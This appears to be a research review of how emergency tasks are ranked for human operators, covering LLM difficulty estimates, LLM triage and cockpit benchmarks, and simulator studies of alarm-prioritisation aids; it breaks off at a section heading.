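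The operator's speed can change the best order as well as the finishing time. An expert who can do A in 4 minutes should do the tasks in the order B, D, C, A, and will finish them all on time. An operator who needs 8 minutes for A should use the order B, C, A, D. For one who needs 10 minutes, the best order is C, A, B, D, which gives a loss of 5. If the 10-minute operator uses the 8-minute operator's order instead, A and D are both late and the loss is 13.

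The software has to assume how long an operator will take on each task. For diagnosis, SPAR-H bases its normal level on the average operator, while Control Global's alarm guidance recommends using the longest time an operator would take. The longer figure is safer for deciding how early an alarm should sound, because it leaves a margin for everyone. It is less suitable for ordering competing tasks, because extra minutes set aside for one task reduce the time left for the others. The software could instead keep separate times for trainees and experienced staff, or ask the operator for an estimate.

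According to *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017), complexity depends on the person, the task and the situation together. A controller who isolates a pump in three minutes during a quiet drill may need much longer with forty alarms sounding. Times recorded in calm conditions are therefore likely to underestimate how long a task will take in an emergency.

### When a task grows after work begins

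Some tasks look simple until someone starts them. On American Airlines Flight 1400, the trouble began with a single light, which meant that an engine's starter valve was stuck open. The pilots weren't sure what the light meant and didn't turn to the checklist for it. Moments later, the engine fire alarm sounded. A complexity rating based only on that light would have left out most of the work that followed.

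Qantas Flight 32 shows how simple items can add up to a complex problem. Mosier and colleagues describe how its crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts about the engines, hydraulics, electrics, brakes and fuel. The alert system often prompted them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots eventually stopped following the list of malfunctions and worked out which systems they could still use, which gave them a workable plan for landing. Many of the alerts probably looked manageable one at a time. The difficulty came largely from how the failures affected one another, and a task manager that rates each item separately will not account for that.

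If the operator is still working on a task after the expected time, the software should increase its estimate and work out the order again.

### How well language models estimate difficulty for people

A language model can estimate a task's difficulty from a written description. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared such estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates put the tasks in order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates scored 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although the model had only each task's title and description and the developers knew the project. However, the model overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

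Bunched estimates can ruin a schedule even when they rank the tasks correctly by length. If the software allows 6 minutes for A, 2 for B, 2.5 for C and 3 for D, the best order on those estimates is D, C, A, B, which should make only B late, for a loss of 2. In reality, A finishes at minute 13 and B at minute 14, so both are late and the loss is 12.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how long people would need to fix software faults, and the estimates were similarly bunched. On a set of cybersecurity puzzles, the two models put the puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the overestimate may arise because the recorded times were those of the first people to solve each puzzle.

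Liu and colleagues' method infers a task's difficulty from which AI models can solve it, then converts that difficulty to minutes using tasks with known human times. For the puzzles, 92.3% of its estimates fell between half and double the recorded time. That is good for comparing AI systems but imprecise for an emergency, since by that standard an estimate of 4 minutes for task A would count as accurate. The method also needs results from many models on the same task, which nobody will have for a new emergency.

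Local examples may help a model rate complexity. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had four models predict story points, which software teams use to score the effort they expect a job to take. Across 16 projects, even without examples, the models did better than an earlier kind of model trained on 80% of the project's data, and a few examples improved them further. But story points are developers' estimates, so the models were matching those rather than the time the work took. In Anthropic's test against recorded times, ten examples lowered Claude's rank correlation to 0.39.

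The weakest results come from medicine. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to judge how hard exam questions were for students. On 667 medical licensing questions, each tried by over 300 medical students, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.41 for school mathematics. GPT-5 did best on the medical questions, with 0.36. The more advanced models tended to overestimate the students' ability. A task manager that overestimated people in the same way would allow too little time for work they find hard.

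Asking several models might not reveal the error, because the models agreed with one another more than with the students' results. Exam questions and software jobs also differ greatly from a failing engine or a flooded control room. An airline or plant that wants reliable durations would do better to time its own crews in a simulator with alarms sounding.

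## How well do language models rank and classify emergency tasks?

Besides estimating difficulty for a task manager, a language model can use a written description of an event to work out what needs doing, check whether the task is already on the list and rate its priority. In tests on aircraft emergencies and hospital patients, models often did this correctly. But they rated some emergencies too low, and their ratings could change with the wording of a case or the form of the answer.

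### From an event to a place in the queue

Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, describe a complete task manager that relies on a language model. They developed it at the software company SAP for business work such as finance, purchasing and factory maintenance. It passes tasks to specialised AI programs, called agents, rather than to a human operator. It is not an emergency system, but a task manager for an emergency control room could use the same steps.

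One test scenario does resemble an industrial emergency. The system is planning maintenance for nine steam turbines when the main air compressor fails, leaving 18 minutes before the nitrogen supply fails too. Soon afterwards, it receives requests for a routine check of cooling fans and a better work rota for technicians.

These events arrive without priorities. For each one, the model receives written instructions (the prompt), the event's details and a list of waiting tasks. It must either create a new task or merge the event into an existing one, then describe the task's goal, give a reason and choose a priority label. In the prompt, "low" is reserved for information and routine maintenance, "medium" is the default for standard events, and "high" is for important events that need timely attention. Conventional software then checks that the answer is valid, calculates a score and starts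 the task with the highest score.

Under the prompt, all waiting tasks must be independent, and the model may merge only events that are clearly related. Merging helped in the largest simulated company, where answers about related events contained 56–57% of the expected information with the task manager and 34–35% without it. Merging usually worked well when it worked at all, but the answers were very poor when it failed.

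Tasks are also hard to keep independent when failures affect one another, as they did on Qantas Flight 32. If two such failures become separate tasks, the SAP score doesn't show that one has to come first. The required answer format also lets the model "ignore" an event, although the prompt offers only creating and merging. A designer adapting the system for emergencies should probably remove the "ignore" option.

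### Can minor work stay ahead of a new emergency?

The score rewards tasks that have waited a long time and tasks that are nearly finished:

score = base × (1 + age bonus) + progress bonus

The base is 1 for low priority, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The progress bonus is half the fraction of the task already completed, so it approaches 0.5 near the end. The age bonus is zero until a task is older than the average task in the queue. It is 0.1 at twice the average age, 0.2 at three times, and so on. Without any age bonus, the scores are:

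| Priority label | New task | Task 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Medium | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| High | 3.00 | 3.45 |

The progress bonus therefore can't keep a nearly finished minor task above a new serious one, as long as the model labels the minor task "low" and the serious one "high". In the compressor scenario, the turbine planning would score at most about 1.5, and the compressor failure would score 3.

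The age bonus can change this. A nearly finished low-priority task can overtake a new high-priority one only if it is more than 16 times the average age, which requires at least 17 tasks in the queue. A nearly finished medium-priority task can do so at about 3.5 times the average age.

An alarm flood could easily produce that ratio, because a burst of new tasks lowers the average age. Suppose a medium-priority job is 90% complete and 40 minutes old when five high-priority alarms arrive. A minute later, the average age of the six tasks is about 7.7 minutes. The old job's age is 5.3 times the average and it scores about 3.3, so it stays ahead of all five alarms. Capping the age bonus at 0.25 would prevent this. Minor tasks could then wait indefinitely while more serious ones kept arriving, but in an emergency that is usually the better risk.

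Tasks with the same label are a bigger problem. Within the "high" group, the order depends only on age and progress, so a nearly finished report scores 3.45 and stays ahead of the compressor failure. The 18 minutes left before the nitrogen fails may help the model choose a label, but the formula doesn't include deadlines or how long the work will take.

In the simulation, the task manager cut the average wait for high-priority events by 14–75% compared with handling events in order of arrival. In one large set-up, the wait fell from 305 seconds to 79. The simulated agents replied faster than real ones would, so the percentages are more useful than the seconds. The system can't switch to an urgent task while it waits for an agent's reply. Dhanyamraju and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the right label, although the label matters more than either bonus. If the model had labelled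 the compressor failure "medium", the failure would have scored only 2.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. The tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend. Each model acted as the monitoring pilot, who watches the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems while the captain flies. It could read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit, but it had no checklist, so it had to recall the procedure from its training.

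The main measure is a safety-gated success rate. A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety rule. A violation counts even if the model later corrects the dangerous action. Each model attempted each task three times.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks completed successfully all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
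| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
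| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the most critical goals but left others unfinished. Of 25 omitted steps recorded for GPT-5.6-sol, it carried out 22 in another run of the same task, so a lack of knowledge often wasn't the whole explanation. A checklist might prevent many such omissions, so these scores probably understate what a well-equipped assistant could do.

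Some errors came from general knowledge that didn't fit the aircraft. Several models closed a cooling flap on a burning engine to cut off the fire's air, although the procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open it. In an electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery on, and the fire warning stayed lit. The model suggested that the warning might remain on until a reset, then opened the air vents, restored power and ended the task with the fire still burning. A task manager that misclassified a warning of a real fire could remove the most important item from its list.

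AeroCopilotBench tests whether a model can carry out a procedure, including some rules about the order of steps. After an engine failure in the Cessna, for example, the model must establish a safe gliding speed early. But each task contains only one emergency procedure, and the captain handles the flying, so the test can't show whether a model can identify the more urgent of two problems, such as a fire and a fuel leak. The simulated aircraft also changes only when the model operates a control, so a fire doesn't spread while the model checks its instruments.

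In an earlier nuclear study, *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify plant events and recommend actions, with accuracy of up to 100% on new incidents. The study has a similar limit, since the models worked through one initiating event at a time and did not rank competing tasks.

### Triage ratings for real patients

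Hospital triage is closer to ranking, because staff rate patients to decide whom to treat first. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. The rating also depends on how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need, so it mixes urgency with something like complexity.

Researchers often measure agreement on these ratings with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports published values from 0.125 to 0.899 for language models and human raters. With a range this wide, the choice of model, cases and test method matters a great deal.

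Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. They measured how closely the models' ratings agreed with those of the physicians who had triaged the patients, using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.467 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.465. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402 in the detailed results, although it is level with DeepSeek in the paper's summary. Qwen 3 and Grok 4.0 scored between Claude and GPT-5, which scored 0.258 in its Thinking mode and 0.176 in its Instant mode.

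The models in this study generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. This is safer for the patient being rated, but it can delay others if too many go to the front of the queue. The comparison leaves out unusable answers, such as those naming a clinic that didn't exist, though a live task manager would still have to place those patients. DeepSeek had the best agreement but also the most exclusions, at 9.6% of cases.

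People also disagree about triage. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same rating as physicians for 53.1% of about 1,500 patients, while ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study counted every disagreement with a physician as an error, so these results don't prove that ChatGPT 4o was better at triage than the nurses. They show that a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without a human comparison on the same patients.

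### How often do models rate emergencies too low?

Under-ranking, which doctors call under-triage, means giving an item a lower priority than it should have. It matters more than overall accuracy when a delay could kill someone.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge urgency, using 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Fifty described situations that needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of these (8%) as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%). Physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. The tests took place in July 2026, so the results may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

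Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but don't name the model version behind it. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

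Those 64 responses came from only four written cases, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It may therefore be weak mainly on conditions whose danger depends on how they develop, and the 52% is not a general error rate for emergencies.

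Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test with six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the four emergency cases without the added variations. On these, ChatGPT Health had made one error in four. The six models' combined under-ranking rate depended heavily on the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

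| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the free-text answers by each converting every answer to a letter. Some advice didn't fit a single letter well. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, getting medical care that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high. The scoring models often recorded this as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered the ketoacidosis advice safe, and also disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department.

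A task manager that stores only "medium" would lose the condition in the same way. It could instead store the condition with the rating, for example "medium, but high if ketones are raised", and prompt someone to measure ketones.

### Do ratings change when the emergency doesn't?

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In another asthma test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter-choice runs and all 25 of the free-answer runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. A designer therefore can't assume either format is safer, and would need to test the exact model and prompt the operator will use.

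The arrangement of answer options can also affect a model's triage accuracy. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that some small open models were more accurate with multiple choice than with free-text answers, but Gemma 3 4B was less accurate. Shuffling which letter stood for which answer restored Gemma's accuracy to its free-text level.

Comments from other people can shift a rating too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks in which family or friends played down the symptoms, the share of ratings that shifted in borderline cases rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed ratings were still medically acceptable. The patient's race, sex and access to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. The data are consistent with an under-ranking rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage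 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

Models can also answer the same question differently at different times. In the study of breathing and lung questions, the researchers asked each question twice, about ten days apart. The clinical advice was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Some differences may reflect updates to the services rather than chance. If each rating on a ten-item list independently had a 94% chance of staying the same, there would be a 46% chance that at least one changed.

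### New evidence and the first complaint

A rating should change when important new information arrives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' ratings do, using conversations between nurses and patients. Six models rated each patient after the opening exchange and again at four later points. Language models had written 425 of the conversations from patient records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

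With a complete written record, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.701 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.592. Both did worse with the conversations, and giving them more of the conversation did not significantly improve their results. Removing later exchanges made almost no difference. Removing the opening, where the patient gives the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings at every later point. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, agreement recovered once the models reached it. Shuffling the exchanges also changed the results, so the order of information affected the ratings too.

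The researchers then let the models and three clinicians decide when they had heard enough to rate each of 50 patients. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off. In the earlier test, switching it on did not make them benefit from later evidence.

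The models could recognise danger signs in the later exchanges. Claude and GPT-5.5 both identified an average of 3.8 danger signs per case in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet the four open models assigned less probability to the correct rating as the conversation continued. A task manager with this weakness might keep rating an engine fault by its first warning light even after the fire alarm had sounded. Designers could have the model find the danger signs and use a fixed rule to raise the priority when one appears.

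Averaging several models' ratings may not help much. The six models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the correct ratings, and their majority vote also got worse as the conversations continued.

### Choosing between two patients

Most triage studies rate patients one at a time. A task manager could instead ask a model which of two items should come first, much as Funk's theory compares cockpit tasks in pairs. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini this way, using notes from 228,104 pediatric emergency visits. It picked the child with the more urgent rating 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the two ratings were further apart.

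At 73% accuracy, a model comparing every pair of ten tasks would get about 12 of the 45 comparisons wrong. Some of those errors might cancel out when the software combines the comparisons into a list. Others could produce a circle, in which the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A. No order fits all three choices, so the software's list must contradict at least one.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a consistency score that falls from 1 to 0 as the number of circles approaches its maximum. Four tasks can contain at most two circles, so one circle gives a score of 0.5. It also measures how closely the final lists match when the process is repeated with a new sample of pairs.

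When ranking emergency patients, Llama 3 8B produced the fewest circles of the three models tested but the least stable lists. Qwen2.5 7B produced the most circles and the most stable lists, and a small DeepSeek model came between them on both measures. All three are small, older models, so stronger ones may do better. But circles and stability need to be tested separately, and neither test can detect a model that is consistently wrong. For example, a model that always put the newest alarm first would produce no circles.

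## Do operators perform better when a machine ranks their alarms and tasks?

In simulator experiments, operators have sometimes done better when a machine ranked their alarms or tasks, mainly when they faced many problems at once. The evidence comes from airline pilots who tested a cockpit task manager in the 1990s, and from a study published in 2025 in which mostly engineering students ran a simulated chemical plant. Many participants also had other kinds of help, so the benefit of the ranking itself is hard to measure.

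### How the AgendaManager made its list

Ken Funk's group at Oregon State University built the AgendaManager to show pilots what needed their attention. The group's earlier Cockpit Task Management System covered the pilots' own tasks. The AgendaManager also covered the goals set in the autopilot and other automatic systems, which can differ from the pilots' goals without the pilots noticing.

Funk, Cha and colleagues, in *Development and Evaluation of an Aid to Facilitate Agenda Management*, give two fatal examples. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus accidentally started an automatic climb while trying to land. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Near Cali in 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 accidentally set the flight computer to head for the wrong navigation point. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

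To detect such a conflict, the software needs information about what the pilot intends, which the AgendaManager got from the radio. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 9,000 feet, the pilot normally repeats the instruction. A speech recogniser processed these replies, and the software turned each one into a goal. It got the autopilot's goals from the simulator. Funk's group also experimented with inferring a pilot's goals without speech, but left that method out of the version it tested.

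Faults produced goals too. For example, if the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced, the software added the goal of rebalancing it. A small program attached to each goal checked whether anyone was working on it and whether the work was going well enough. Another program compared each new goal with the existing ones to find conflicts, and ordered the list by importance and urgency.

Funk and Braune illustrate the display with a flight that has several problems at once:

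| Place on the list | Item | Colour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Fire in the left engine | Red | Critical fault |
| Next | Slow to 240 knots | Amber | Too fast and not slowing down |
| Next | Descend to 9,000 feet | Amber | Autopilot set to 8,000 feet |
| Next | Hold the present heading | Grey | Satisfactory |
| Below the flying goals | Low hydraulic pressure | Amber | Needs correcting |
| Bottom | Unbalanced fuel | White | Correction going well, but the pilot must stop it later |

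This list includes the ordinary work of flying, so a similar display might have shown the Everglades crew that their aircraft was no longer holding 2,000 feet. The software ranked the engine fire above the flying goals and the hydraulic fault below them, so it didn't apply the aviate-first rule rigidly.

The AgendaManager only displayed information. Its designers wanted to leave the pilot in control and to avoid adding work, so pilots did not have to enter tasks or answer questions from the software.

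### The test with airline pilots

Funk and Braune compared the AgendaManager with a model of a conventional alerting system, the Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System (EICAS). Ten airline pilots took part, but the researchers used the first two to refine the scenarios and fix problems, and compared the systems with the other eight. Each pilot spent 40 minutes training the speech recogniser, learned to use the simulator and both displays, and then flew two half-hour scenarios, one with each system. The researchers balanced the pairing of systems and scenarios, and introduced faults and conflicting goals for the pilots to correct.

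The results below include p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | AgendaManager | EICAS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order among system faults | 100% | 100% | None |
| Time to correct a system fault | 19.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds | 0.98 |
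| Time to program the autopilot | 7.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 0.14 |
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Time to resolve a goal conflict | 34.7 seconds | 53.6 seconds | 0.082 |
| Correct order between faults and flying | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Average number of unsatisfactory tasks | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.047 |
| Time with every task satisfactory | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |
| Pilots' rating, from −5 to +5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.0006 |

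The pilots were much better at choosing between a fault and a flying task when they had the AgendaManager, though they still got the order wrong 28% of the time. They also kept every task satisfactory for longer, a difference of 13 percentage points, or about four minutes of a half-hour flight. The result for correcting goal conflicts is less certain. Funk and Braune call it significant at the 0.05 level, but the p-value in their table is slightly above that.

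When pilots had to choose between two system faults, they got the order right every time with either display, so the scenarios were too easy to show whether the AgendaManager could improve that choice. Its clearest benefit came when faults competed with flying tasks, which EICAS did not cover in the same way. Some of that benefit may have come from listing the flying tasks at all, and some from the conflict warnings or the colours that marked unsatisfactory work. Testing a version with the same items in random order would have helped to show how much the ranking contributed.

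The scoring may also have favoured the AgendaManager, because its software recorded the data for every measure except the pilots' ratings, and its rules determined whether a task was satisfactory. A pilot who followed the display was therefore likely to score well, even if another way of handling the flight would have been just as safe.

With only eight pilots, chance could also account for some of the differences. A strict correction for eight statistical tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, and only the pilots' ratings would meet it. Still, six of the nine measures clearly favoured the AgendaManager, and only the time to program the autopilot noticeably favoured EICAS.

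The simulator was fairly basic and had controls for one pilot, although all the participants normally flew with another. They also improved with practice between the two flights, which suggests that they needed more training. The speech recogniser missed 5–10% of their goals, and the experimenter had to enter those by hand. In a real cockpit, a missed goal would have been missing from the list, so the software could not have warned the pilot that the autopilot was set differently. Better speech recognition would reduce this problem, as would sending controllers' instructions to the aircraft as data, which Funk and Braune expected to happen.

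### The experiment in a simulated chemical plant

In the formaldehyde plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues gave some participants prioritised alarms and no other new aid, which comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All white | Paper | No | 22 |
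| Priority | Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 23 |
| On-screen | Coloured by priority | On screen | No | 21 |
| AI | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes | 21 |

The simulator had 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms irrelevant to the problem (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The display marked high-priority alarms red, medium-priority orange and low-priority yellow (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The researchers also expected this system to filter out non-critical alarms, but the baseline and priority groups had similar numbers of alarms in the hardest scenario, so the colours were probably the main difference there. The colours sorted alarms into three classes but did not show the operator which of two red alarms to handle first.

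The paper procedures were in a booklet with a table of contents and yellow tags marking the sections of the plant. On the screen, participants clicked on a section and then an alarm to see what to do. The AI added a shorter procedure suited to the current state of the plant. It also gave the cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm sounded.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI could also recommend an exact control setting. One part of the system used expert knowledge of the plant to estimate a safe range. A second part, trained by trial and error, chose a value. If that value fell outside the range, the display showed only the range. This AI gave advice about how to handle a problem, so the results do not measure the benefit of a better ranking.

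Participants had 30 to 45 minutes of training, then all worked through the three scenarios in the same order. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the medium scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed. The hardest was the reactor cooling fault with the alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair that fault, so the operator had to keep the reactor safe in the meantime.

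### Did the priority colours help?

The clearest test of the colours is the comparison between the baseline and priority groups, because both used paper procedures and neither had AI advice. In the two easier scenarios, only 2 of 22 statistical comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. In the easiest scenario, the priority group had fewer alarms and acknowledged more alarms than the baseline group.

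The colours made more difference during the alarm flood, where five of nine comparisons were significant. Most importantly, the priority group had a lower error rate (p = 0.034). Its outcomes were also less severe, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

The priority group had longer "response times" in this scenario. Amazu and colleagues define this measure as how long operators kept the plant under control before the temperature rose sharply, so a longer time is better and the result supports using the colours. However, they discuss the longer times as if they were a drawback.

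The other significant results are harder to interpret. The priority group acknowledged and silenced more alarms, which could mean that they managed alarms better or that they spent time on unimportant ones. Amazu and colleagues also report that this group was less accurate at setting the controls to the recommended values. The colours may have helped people notice the right problem but not make the right adjustment.

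During each scenario, the researchers asked participants which of two named alarms they should check first and why. The question was meant to measure their awareness of the situation, but it also prompted the baseline group to think about priorities. This may have reduced the difference between the two groups, and so the measured benefit of the colours.

### Did paper procedures beat the AI?

Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. One was a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events and conditions depend on one another. The other was logistic regression, which combines weighted factors into a probability. For the easiest scenario, both models gave every group a chance of at least 94%. The estimates for the other two were:

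| Group | Medium scenario, Bayesian network | Medium scenario, logistic regression | Hardest scenario, Bayesian network | Hardest scenario, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Priority | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

In the hardest scenario, the Bayesian network estimates that the priority group has the best chance of success, at 52%, against 31% for the AI group. Amazu and colleagues emphasise this result in their conclusion, but logistic regression on the same experiment puts the AI group first, with 45% against 38%.

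The disagreement probably arises partly because the logistic regression treats the group number as a single scale from 1 to 4, so each step must change the odds of success in the same direction. The regression therefore cannot easily show a peak in the second group followed by a fall. The Bayesian network can, but with so few people in each group, a pattern it shows may be due to chance. The network predicted individual results slightly more accurately (89.5% against 86%), but this does not settle which group did best.

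Direct comparisons of error rates don't show that paper procedures were better. When both groups had prioritised alarms, the difference between paper and on-screen procedures had a p-value of 0.555 in the hardest scenario. The difference between on-screen procedures with and without AI advice had a p-value of 0.176. Amazu and colleagues compared each group only with the one before it, so they did not directly test the priority group against the AI group.

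The Bayesian network's estimated probabilities also differ from a simple count of who succeeded, so "52%" doesn't mean that exactly 52% of the priority group succeeded. In groups of 21, the network's five-point gap between the on-screen and AI groups is about one person. Such a small gap would normally give a p-value much closer to 1 than 0.176, so the actual error rates were probably further apart than the network's estimates.

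Amazu and colleagues suggest that paper procedures may have an advantage in very complex situations because they are familiar and simple, but did not test this. All participants were new to the simulator, and ratings of their training and familiarity did not help predict success in a later model. The priority group did rate its procedures slightly more helpful on average than the other groups did, which weakly supports the idea.

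There are other possible explanations. The on-screen procedures shared a display with the alarm list, so participants may have found it harder to follow both during a flood of alarms. The researchers also asked the AI group about the AI's advice instead of which alarm to check first, so the priority group may have benefited from a reminder that the AI group did not get.

The researchers added the aids one after another, so no group used AI advice with paper procedures. Such a group would have helped show whether any disadvantage came from the AI, the screen or the combination of the two.

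### Where the AI advice helped

The AI was more clearly useful in the two easier scenarios. In both, the AI group reacted faster, brought the pressure back to normal sooner and had fewer alarms than the on-screen group. In the medium scenario, its outcomes were also less severe. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

Early advice can prevent some alarms from sounding, which may help an operator more than sorting them afterwards. This works best when the operator can fix the fault. In the hardest scenario, nobody in the control room could repair the cooling system, so even good advice could only help the operator limit the damage. Abbas and colleagues also observe that participants had difficulty following the AI's recommendations precisely during the alarm flood.

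Eye-tracking showed that some participants who had the AI concentrated on its advice, some relied on the on-screen procedures, and others checked one against the other. An average for the AI group therefore includes people who made little use of the AI.

Abbas and colleagues' paper should not count as a second experiment confirming these results. It compares 47 people who had on-screen procedures with or without the AI, and cites the dataset of 92 participants as its source, so these are largely or entirely the same people as the on-screen and AI groups in the 2025 study. The paper gives the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

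Averaged over all three scenarios, the AI group was faster and had fewer alarms than the group without AI, but recovery rates and the severity of outcomes were about the same in both groups. The paper contradicts itself on overall performance and awareness of the situation. The group without AI performed better overall according to the detailed analysis, but the AI group did according to the discussion. People using the AI were less aware of the situation according to the discussion, but more aware according to the conclusion. Neither result is reliable enough to use as evidence for or against the AI.

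### Would real operators benefit in the same way?

The participants in the plant experiment were mostly students, with an average age of 25. Experienced controllers may already know which alarms matter, so the colours might help them less. But they also work with more alarms than the simulator's 80, so the colours could help them more during an alarm flood. An experiment with working controllers in a simulator of their own plant would be a much better guide to how much the colours help them.

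The benefit also depends on how carefully a plant assigns its priorities. The researchers chose the colours for a simulator and scenarios they had adapted, and did not test the effect of wrong colours. If 35% of the simulator's alarms were red, matching the average share of high-priority alarms in the Energy Institute's figures, 28 of its alarms could be red, and the colours would help the operator much less in deciding where to start.

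## How can a ranking push an important item out of sight?

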